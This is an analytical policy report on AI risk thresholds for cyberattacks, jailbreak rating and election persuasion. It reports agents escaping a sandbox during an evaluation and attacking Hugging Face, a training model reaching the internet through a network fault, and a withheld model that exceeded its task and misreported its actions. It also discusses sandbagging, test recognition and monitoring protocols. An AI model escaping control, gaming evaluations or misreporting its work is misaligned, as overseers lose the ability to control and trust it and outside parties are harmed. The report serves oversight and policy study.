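- One important Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- An error in the network's configuration let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of their reach at the start.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A hospital with old computers and a small security team might be an easier target than Zero Energy, even with people monitoring the hospital's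 network.

### How cyberattacks differ from weapons

Cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers can estimate the number of attempts and the usual losses from records instead of relying entirely on expert opinion. The 2025 commentary also argues that people will probably misuse a model on a small scale, and others will notice, before anyone causes a disaster with it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can then withdraw it. However, records of thousands of thefts and ransom demands contain little information about rare attacks that black out a region. Software that spreads by itself could also do most of its damage before the developer withdrew the model.

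Defenders can use the same models. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, has started to release fixes, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform, and found and fixed several.

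Each fix also changes the baseline, because a model's ability to exploit a flaw is nearly useless once everyone has installed the update. But many organisations are slow to do this. Suppose 1,000 utilities use the same faulty software, and 900 install the fix within a week while the other 100 take a year. If each of those 100 serves 50,000 people, five million people are still at risk after the first week, even though the number of exposed utilities has fallen by 90%. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems that they can't update, but disconnecting a system is hard when it runs a water plant.

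### A fixed line or an adaptive one?

The case for an adaptive threshold is stronger for cyberattacks than for weapons. A model that could break into most companies in 2026 may be fairly harmless in 2029 if defenders have used similar models to repair their software. A fixed threshold would still restrict that model, and might keep defenders from using it for repairs. OpenAI's definition is already somewhat adaptive, because a system that counts as hardened today may not in three years.

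Tests of AI models' cyber capabilities go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long they would take a human. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, and had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026.

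Supporters of a fixed threshold worry that a developer could claim defences have improved, and argue for a higher threshold, just as its own model reaches the existing one. Outsiders would find this claim hard to check. An average improvement across all companies also doesn't protect a hospital that hasn't updated its computers, and the places with the weakest defences may be the ones where failure does the most harm.

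Restricting access to one company's model also protects infrastructure only for a limited time. AISI found that two leading models with published weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Astra, a comparable model could become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. AISI doesn't claim that the gap will hold for the latest jumps in capability.

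A government could combine the two approaches by fixing the harm and updating the test. It could decide that a given chance of 100,000 households losing power for more than two days is intolerable, and keep that limit fixed. Every few months, testers would reassess what a model would have to do to cause such an outage, based on the defences that utilities actually have rather than those recommended to them. An independent body would need to make these revisions.

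In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common measure for one part of this problem, the failure of safeguards. Its draft scale rates jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Each jailbreak gets four scores from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*:

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
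| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Close to the model's ability without safeguards |
| Scope | Works for one action or target | Works across unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs skilled people to guide it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money or special access | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain counts most. A jailbreak that only helps someone flood a website with traffic would rate low, because attackers can already buy that service. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

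A shared scale could make it easier to compare companies' safeguards than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" does. But it rates the failure of a safeguard, not the harm that follows, and its moving baseline allows the same risk creep as in uplift studies. A jailbreak could score 2 for capability gain in 2026 and 0 in 2028 even if the developer fixed nothing.

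## Deciding that a threshold has been crossed, and what follows

A test of an AI model produces an estimate with a margin of error. If the whole margin lies on one side of a threshold, it is easy to decide whether the model has crossed it. But often the margin straddles the threshold, and someone has to decide how to treat a model that may or may not have crossed it.

### The average or the upper end

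Raman and colleagues describe two rules that a developer could apply to an uplift study. Under the lenient rule, a model passes if the average measured uplift is below the threshold. Under the strict rule, it passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below the threshold. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of studies.

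In a hypothetical study with 40 novices in each group, two people (5%) succeed with only the internet and nine (22.5%) succeed with the model. The measured uplift is 17.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 32. The Berkeley threshold for weapons is 25 points, so the model passes under the lenient rule and fails under the strict one. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 10.2 and 24.8 points, and the model would narrowly pass under both rules. Raman and colleagues therefore advise developers to run a larger study when the interval overlaps the threshold.

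The lenient rule lets through too many dangerous models. If the true uplift were 30 points, about one in four of the smaller studies would still put it below 25. The strict rule would catch nearly all of these cases, but it would also fail a model with a true uplift of only 10 points about four times in ten.

For weapons, the strict rule seems better, because wrongly restricting a model does far less harm than helping someone start an epidemic. It also gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger study, since a wide interval counts against its model. Under the lenient rule, a dangerous model is most likely to pass when the study is small and noisy.

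### How many people a study needs

Researchers choose the size of a study with a power calculation. They decide which difference they want to detect, how likely they want to be to detect it if it is real (usually 80%), and how much risk of a false alarm they will accept (usually 5%). If a is the success rate without the model, b is the rate with it, and m is the average of the two, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

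[1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small differences need very large studies:

| Success rate without the model | Success rate with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | About 35 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 1% | 1.2% | About 43,000 |

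The first row shows a 25-point rise, so a developer can test the Berkeley threshold with about 70 volunteers. The second row shows a rise of only five points, but it doubles an attacker's chance of success. A study with 35 people in each group would detect it only about one time in eight. The last row shows the 0.2-point rise that the regulator in the earlier worked example would accept.

A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of safety unless the study was large enough to detect the difference that matters. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, was much too small to detect a doubling from 5% to 10%.

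### Margins of safety

One way to deal with this uncertainty is to set the threshold below the point where the danger becomes severe. Raman and colleagues recommend acting at a "substantial" increase in risk, which they define as more than merely detectable. The gap leaves room for testers failing to draw out a model's full abilities and for changes between assessments, such as cheaper computing that lets more people retrain a model with published weights.

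Google uses an early warning for a similar purpose. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview crossed Google's "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks in 2025. The model had not reached the critical level, but Google thought a revised version might within months and sped up its work on safeguards. An early warning is only useful if it leaves enough time to finish that work, so a company whose models improve quickly needs a wider margin between the warning and the critical level.

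The right margin may also vary with the model's use. A model with a slight risk of leaking private data might be acceptable for writing advertisements but not for handling medical records. Raman and colleagues suggest that regulators could ban a model from fields such as healthcare and lending while estimates of its risk remain very uncertain, even if nobody has shown that the risk is intolerable.

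### Acting on a possibility

In a precautionary designation, a developer treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule this out. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT agent in 2025 and with Astra on 7 August 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic also added protections against jailbreaks and weight theft for Claude Opus 4, although, according to Newman and colleagues, it had judged that the model's behaviour was not a major new risk.

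A developer that waits to act until a crossing is more likely than not will usually have waited far too long. For example, suppose extra safeguards would cost $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model has the dangerous ability. They are worth adding if the probability that it has the ability is above 2%. If they would prevent only half the harm, the figure rises to 4%.

Precaution also puts the burden of testing on the company that wants to release the model, because a developer that tests badly can rule out very little. But "cannot rule out" needs a standard for how much evidence is enough, since nobody can rule out every ability with certainty and a company in a hurry may settle for a few reassuring tests. The precaution looks justified in Astra's case, because OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later and had applied stricter security in the meantime.

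### Models that recognise a test

These rules assume that tests reveal what a model can do. A model might instead perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow its developer's rules only when it appears to be under test. Testers could then miss that it has crossed a threshold, whether for biological weapons, cyberattacks or any other risk.

Raman and colleagues propose that a model poses an intolerable risk if it can "substantially and persistently" deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety. They are confident about this threshold but acknowledge that developers can't yet detect such deception reliably. As a stand-in, they suggest measuring how often a model can tell a test from real use. A model that guesses would be right 50% of the time, and they would treat 60% as intolerable unless there is strong evidence that the model behaves as intended. The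 developer would test for this often during training, and stop making the model larger or more capable if it reached 60%.

The measurement takes much less work than an uplift study. About 200 questions are enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from 50% with the usual 80% power, and a model can answer them in minutes. But half of the questions have to come from real use, because if 60% came from tests, a model that always answered "test" would reach the threshold without being able to tell the two apart.

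The result also depends on how realistic the tests are. A model may easily recognise a puzzle with an obvious hidden answer as a test but not a copy of an ordinary office task, so a developer could lower the score by choosing more realistic tests. Raman and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem, which is that a model that recognised tests perfectly could answer these questions at random, score 50% and appear to have no such ability.

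In system cards from 2025 and 2026, developers describe models that sometimes remark in their written reasoning that a situation looks like a test. These remarks don't show how accurate the models are, because a model may also suspect a test during real work. But they suggest that leading models can probably tell tests from real work better than chance, and the 60% threshold is not much above chance. If most leading models exceed it, the threshold no longer separates the more worrying models from the less worrying ones. The decision then depends on the exception for strong evidence of good behaviour, for which Raman and colleagues set no standard.

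OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set "specific blocking thresholds", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. How much a model's behaviour changes when it appears to recognise a test might be a more useful measure than how accurately it recognises tests. A model that recognises every test but behaves the same in real use is much less dangerous than one that recognises only a few and hides its abilities in those.

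### What a crossing triggers

The usual first response is to add safeguards. If a model reaches OpenAI's High level, OpenAI won't deploy it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also do this during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. According to OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those leaders. The leaders who make the final decision are therefore also responsible for the company's sales.

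OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring a model as closely as OpenAI monitors Astra takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A threshold that triggers such monitoring gives a company a reason to prefer a lower rating for its model.

A developer can also restrict who may use the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra's strongest cyber functions. It can notify others while it is still deciding on its other responses. Raman and colleagues want developers to report their decisions, and the uncertainty behind them, to regulators or internal review boards as well as to auditors. OpenAI's prompt announcement about Astra in August gave defenders some warning.

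A developer may also have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. To argue that a model in training won't attack outside computers, a developer might claim that the sandbox (an isolated environment for running the model) will contain it, that monitors will detect an escape, and that staff can stop the run in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as failed attempts to break out of the sandbox or the results of a shutdown drill.

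If each of those protections had a 10% chance of failing independently of the others, all three would fail together once in 1,000 attempts. If one weakness could defeat all three, they might fail together once in 10 attempts. A good reviewer would therefore look for shared weaknesses as well as checking each claim.

OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each increase in capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. By November it had introduced them into its own process and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to the public,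 according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

A safety case requires a developer to explain why its safeguards are good enough, which a capability threshold alone does not. But the developer writes the safety case and wants to proceed. Without a critical reader who can reject it, the safety case may become a justification for a decision the developer has already made.

A pause is the most drastic response, and the one that costs the company most if its competitors carry on.

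### How the EU code defines an acceptable risk

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out a more detailed procedure than the Seoul commitments do. For each of the main risks it covers, a developer that signs the code must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and explain why remaining within a given tier would keep the risk acceptable.

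The developer then compares the model with those tiers and leaves a safety margin, which must allow for improvements after the assessment, abilities that testers missed and people who get around the safeguards. It judges each risk separately and then all of them together. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and assess the risks again.

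Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused when it came out. The EU's AI Act is binding either way, including the duties it places on developers of models above its compute threshold. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, while a company that hasn't signed has to show this by other means. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

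The law therefore obliges a developer to reduce the risk but doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable. Under the code, the developer proposes that level and the EU's AI Office can challenge it. Because the developer must also define a tier that its model hasn't reached, it must keep adding higher tiers as its models improve. That is sensible for planning, but it doesn't ensure that any tier marks a point where the developer would stop.

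OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how it meets these European rules and California's. In it, OpenAI notes that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so when the company calls a risk acceptable, outsiders need to know which policy it used.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to METR, which investigated it. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

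OpenAI believes the safeguards it was using for its public products would have prevented the attack, but its monitoring didn't cover every research run that used tools. When the company later replayed the agents' recorded activity with expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

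OpenAI's published threshold didn't cover this danger well. The company required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk during development only at the Critical level, and it hadn't yet rated any model Critical. In effect, it treated models below that level as dangerous mainly after release. The agents did serious damage during a test, before anyone had to decide about a release.

### Did a threshold cause the pauses of 2026?

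Immediately after the attack, and because of it alone, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It also paused some internal work with Astra because of the precautionary designation on 7 August, and eleven days later a significant number of the affected workloads were still on hold. This second pause is the clearest case in 2026 of a published threshold restraining the company that wrote it, because OpenAI's own framework required stronger protection at that level and the company accepted a delay to provide it.

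The threshold's role in the next pause is less clear. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible rating as reasons. It might well have paused after the attack even if Astra had been weaker.

OpenAI's September pause seems to have been a response to a security incident, not to a model crossing a capability threshold. On 20 September, a research model in training that was supposed to have no internet access exploited a fault in OpenAI's network settings and reached a public chatbot. Users' images leaked as a result, according to InfoCom, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and using them with tools. The training pause lasted 11 days, according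 to ITHome, a Chinese technology site.

The September incident also tested a different kind of threshold, a time limit for responding to alerts. In August, OpenAI had announced that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Unless the alert had a lower priority, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

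OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. This makes carrying out the command faster, but it doesn't shorten the time people spend deciding whether to give it, which was probably the larger part of the delay in September.

### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to do, and it didn't always tell users accurately what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, which Jain described as a trade-off because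 persistence can lead a model to carry on when it should stop and ask.

This is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a commercial release. It doesn't show that the capability thresholds did so, because the problem was how the model tended to behave rather than its capabilities. GPT-6 Astra had already reached Critical, and OpenAI had released it with safeguards.

The bar Jain mentioned was OpenAI's own standard for staying within a task and reporting honestly. OpenAI seems to have applied it strictly, but outsiders can't easily judge how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether OpenAI applied the same standard to the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, when releasing it that autumn.

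### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models advanced faster than its ability to make them safe. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it dropped the promise to stop on its own whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company now relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

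Anthropic's argument that a lone pause lets less careful developers set the pace has some force. OpenAI similarly complains that its own pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it couldn't tell whether other companies were applying comparable standards. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants shared standards that would require every developer to prove its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a given limit.

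But the earlier pledge was valuable mainly because it applied even when stopping would hurt the company. A promise to pause only with a comfortable lead applies when pausing would hurt it least. Anthropic also signed the EU code, which still commits it to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic itself makes the first judgement of whether they are.

Since dropping the pledge, Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. It says the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. If that is right, Anthropic didn't need an accident or the old pledge to make it wait, though it hasn't cited a published threshold as the reason either.

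### Do companies move their thresholds?

Critics argue that developers loosen their thresholds as their models get closer to crossing them. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. It had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic also loosened its pledge, and its new wording for CB-2 is arguably looser too.

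Defenders reply that the early thresholds were badly drawn. In 2023, developers had to guess which abilities would appear first and which safeguards would work, and they were unlikely to be right every time. Comparing OpenAI's old and new limits can also mislead, because "Medium" referred to the risk that remained after safeguards, while "High" in the 2025 version refers to what a model can do before OpenAI adds them. A highly capable model with excellent safeguards could in principle have qualified for release under both versions. However, the exception for rivals' models did loosen the policy, and the change of definition doesn't explain it.

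Some revisions have also made the rules stricter. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It acknowledged that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. If OpenAI had refused ever to revise a threshold, the gap that the agents had exposed would have remained.

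When a developer changes a threshold, it could make an honest correction easier to recognise by assessing its next model against both the old and new wording and publishing both results. If the model crossed neither threshold, the change would have made no difference to the decision. If it crossed only the old one, the developer would have to explain publicly why that threshold was wrong.

Newman and colleagues think this kind of openness wouldn't be enough. They found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set its cyber threshold, whether a model had crossed it and how to respond. Food and drug companies can't be the only judges of whether their products are safe, and Newman and colleagues want governments, universities and civil society to help set AI thresholds as well as check them. They don't count industry associations as independent, because these associations get nearly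 all their money from the leading developers.

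## Elections and democratic processes

People worry that AI models might damage elections by changing how people vote, spreading false beliefs, lowering trust in elections and the press, or discouraging people from voting. A threshold would have to name one of these harms and the period over which to measure it.

| Harm | What researchers could count | Period | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
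| Changed votes | People in repeated surveys who switch candidates | A campaign | Why they switched, and whether switching was a harm |
| False beliefs | Wrong answers to factual survey questions | Weeks or months | Whether the belief affected anyone's vote |
| Lower trust | Answers to the same survey question each year | Years | Which of many causes lowered it |
| Lower turnout | Ballots cast, from official records | One election | Why people stayed at home |

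Turnout is the easiest to count. If it falls from 62% to 60% in a country with 30 million eligible voters, officials know that 600,000 fewer people voted, but not how many stayed at home because a chatbot gave them the wrong date, because it rained, or because the result seemed certain. Trust is probably the hardest to measure, because a decline may take ten years to become clear in surveys. By then the public will have used dozens of models, so nobody could say which one had crossed a threshold.

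### Choosing a limit

Campaigns exist to change votes, so a limit of zero changed votes would rule out ordinary campaigning. A higher limit is hard to choose because the damage depends on how close the election is. Changing 100,000 votes could overturn a close result but not a landslide, and nobody knows the margin until after the count. A regulator could instead prohibit a model from changing who wins. That is closer to what people fear, but it wouldn't cover a model that misled millions of voters in an election that wasn't close.

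A regulator is also a less obvious choice to set the limit here than for other risks, because a government that restricts political persuasion has an interest in who wins the next election. An independent electoral commission would be better, though it would still have to decide how much influence is too much.

### The Berkeley case study on misinformation

Raman and colleagues examined misinformation, which they define as false information that people share without meaning to deceive. That definition excludes deliberate disinformation, which is much of what people fear in elections. They discuss three ways a model can misinform people by accident: making things up, agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, and failing to correct a false statement in a question.

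They don't recommend a limit on these errors, partly because some may be unavoidable. They suggest checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which researchers call calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. A company could then have the model withhold an answer or add a warning when its confidence is low.

A chatbot could misinform fewer voters if it answered questions about how to vote only when it was confident. If two million people asked it when and where to vote, and 5% of its answers were wrong, it would misinform 100,000 people. If the model were well calibrated and answered only when it was at least 99% confident, at most about 20,000 people would get a wrong answer. Testers could check the model's calibration before release, because these questions have official answers. But calibration can fail when real questions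 differ from those in the tests, for example after a late change to polling places.

For medical uses, Raman and colleagues cite a common product-testing standard of 95% reliability with 95% confidence. A system could meet it by giving 59 correct answers in a row, since one that was right only 95% of the time would do that about once in 20 attempts. A chatbot that just met this standard could still misinform the 100,000 voters in the example, so a threshold for voting information would have to be much stricter.

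Raman and colleagues also want developers to consider how severe and reversible the harm from misinformation is, and how far and fast the misinformation spreads. One way to measure spread is the Breakout Scale, which OpenAI uses for covert influence operations. Its six categories range from a claim that stays within one community on one platform to a campaign that triggers a policy response. Investigators can apply the scale only once a claim has started to spread, so it can guide a response but not the decision whether to release a model.

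Their proposed threshold covers misinformation that causes "immediate severe harms" that faster spread could worsen. Their example is false information about vaccines during a pandemic. They give no number for severity or spread. The word "immediate" also suits elections badly, because a false story about a candidate in March might not affect votes until November, if it affects any.

They also ask whether it is too late to set a threshold, because AI-generated misinformation may already be doing widespread damage to trust in the media and even to democracy. If so, a threshold based on total damage wouldn't distinguish a dangerous new model from a harmless one.

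### OpenAI's persuasion levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) took persuasion as the stand-in for harm. It compared a model's content with what people can already produce:

| Level | How persuasive the model's content could be |
|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | As persuasive as a typical opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person |
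| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, and that a model could make it almost effortless. The company thought a model rated High for persuasion could dramatically affect elections. Its 2023 rule against releasing any model rated above Medium also covered persuasion, but the company acknowledged that the risk levels were speculative.

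Testers can check the Medium level by recruiting ordinary people and comparing them with the model. They can't do the same for High, because OpenAI didn't define a country-wide change agent. The term might mean a party leader or a popular broadcaster, and nobody has measured how far such a person would shift a voter's opinion in a short conversation.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion doesn't meet the framework's criteria. It didn't specify which criteria persuasion failed, but one requires a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A rigged election could put the wrong government in power without causing harm on that scale.

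In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it would instead restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigate misuse, and rely on its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, it included honesty and helping users make their own decisions among the principles, but admitted that its current models don't fully follow the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

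### Was OpenAI right to drop persuasion?

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report objections from several experts. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, argued that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian countries. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies changing their standards.

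Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thinks OpenAI left persuasion out because it regards the danger as mundane and reversible, and he doesn't expect the danger to stay that way. OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a "Research Category", as it did with nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI uses that label for dangers that don't yet qualify for a threshold but need more study.

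An AI safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that it was reasonable for OpenAI to deal with misuse through its terms of service, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Later experiments have weakened the first reason by measuring persuasion quite precisely. The second reason is stronger, since the same ability can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for instance, found that talking to a chatbot made people doubt conspiracy theories they had believed.

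European rules have since brought the subject back. Some members of the European Parliament had complained that a draft of the EU's code of practice made testing for disinformation voluntary, but the final version named harmful manipulation as one of the main risks that developers must assess. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers it, although the company still describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The newer document counts an event as a systemic risk if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. If Blockport is right, manipulating an election would count only if it could lead to deaths or property damage on that scale.

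### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Under Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and the change is likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The definition does not quantify "substantially" or "severe", and Google marks the threshold as exploratory.

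Google recommends moderately strong protection against theft of such a model's weights. It considers more expensive security unnecessary because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning is plausible for a false rumour early in a campaign, but less so for one in the last two days before a vote, when journalists and election officials have little time to correct it.

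*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies that Google DeepMind ran to test for manipulation, with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. One group didn't use AI, another talked to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, and the third talked to a model without those instructions. The researchers then measured attitudes again and observed what people did, such as how they invested in a simulated market or which dietary supplements they preferred.

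The studies measured separately how often a model tried to manipulate people and how often it succeeded. Models used manipulative tactics most when told to, and were least successful on health topics. Success in one field didn't predict success in another, so a test about investments may reveal little about elections. King also cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google DeepMind has used these methods on its Gemini 3 Pro model.

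### How persuasive are the models?

The best evidence on political persuasion comes from two sets of experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. These methods seemed to matter more than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to each person. They also made the models' claims less accurate.

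A compute threshold would therefore be a poor way to identify highly persuasive models. A developer that tests only its finished model may also underestimate what a campaign could achieve by retraining a model with published weights.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of increasingly skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or AI model arguing for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

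| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

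AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

AI affected behavior as well as stated opinions. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

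Under OpenAI's old levels, these models would be more persuasive than Medium requires, since they easily beat ordinary people. They would fall well short of Critical, which requires persuading "almost anyone" against their interests. After talking to AI, 48% of the people who had initially opposed a proposal supported it, and changing their minds didn't necessarily go against their interests. Whether the models would count as High, which would have barred OpenAI from releasing them under its 2023 rule, depends on what counts as a "country-wide change agent".

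### Why a change of opinion isn't a measure of harm

In the first of the 2026 experiments, AI raised average agreement by about 13 points, which could happen without anyone changing sides. If 100 people all moved from 30 to 43, the average would rise by 13 points, but they would all still disagree with the proposal. The average would rise by the same amount if 13 of them changed sides by moving from 0 to 100 and the rest didn't move.

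Many participants changed sides, as the 48% figure shows. However, people are probably less attached to their views on a single policy than to their party. AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue.

A model can change someone's vote without doing harm. Suppose one voter switches candidates after a model accurately explains a tax plan, and another switches after the model invents a scandal. A persuasion test would record the same result for both, although the first is how elections are supposed to work. King distinguishes persuasion that uses evidence to help people act in their own interest from manipulation that exploits their emotions or weaknesses.

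Testers could measure the accuracy of a model's claims as well as their persuasiveness. This would improve the tests, because the 2025 experiments suggest that the most persuasive models may be among the least accurate. But a campaign can also mislead people by carefully selecting true facts. Testers would then need to decide which omissions were unfair, and in politics that decision is likely to be partisan.

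### How many voters a model would have to reach

The effect on an election also depends on how many voters talk to the model. In an invented example, 30 million people vote and the leading candidate is half a percentage point, or 150,000 votes, ahead. A voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 75,000 switches would erase the lead. If a conversation with the model moves 3% of people to the trailing candidate, the model has to reach 2.5 million people, or about 8% of voters. In general:

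share of voters to reach = margin ÷ (2 × share who switch)

| Margin | If 1% switch | If 3% switch | If 10% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 25% of voters | 8% | 2.5% |
| 2 points | 100% | 33% | 10% |
| 5 points | Impossible | 83% | 25% |

A developer can use an experiment to estimate, at least roughly, the share of voters who switch, but it can't know the margin of a future election. The same model could decide a close election but have no chance of deciding one with a wide margin.

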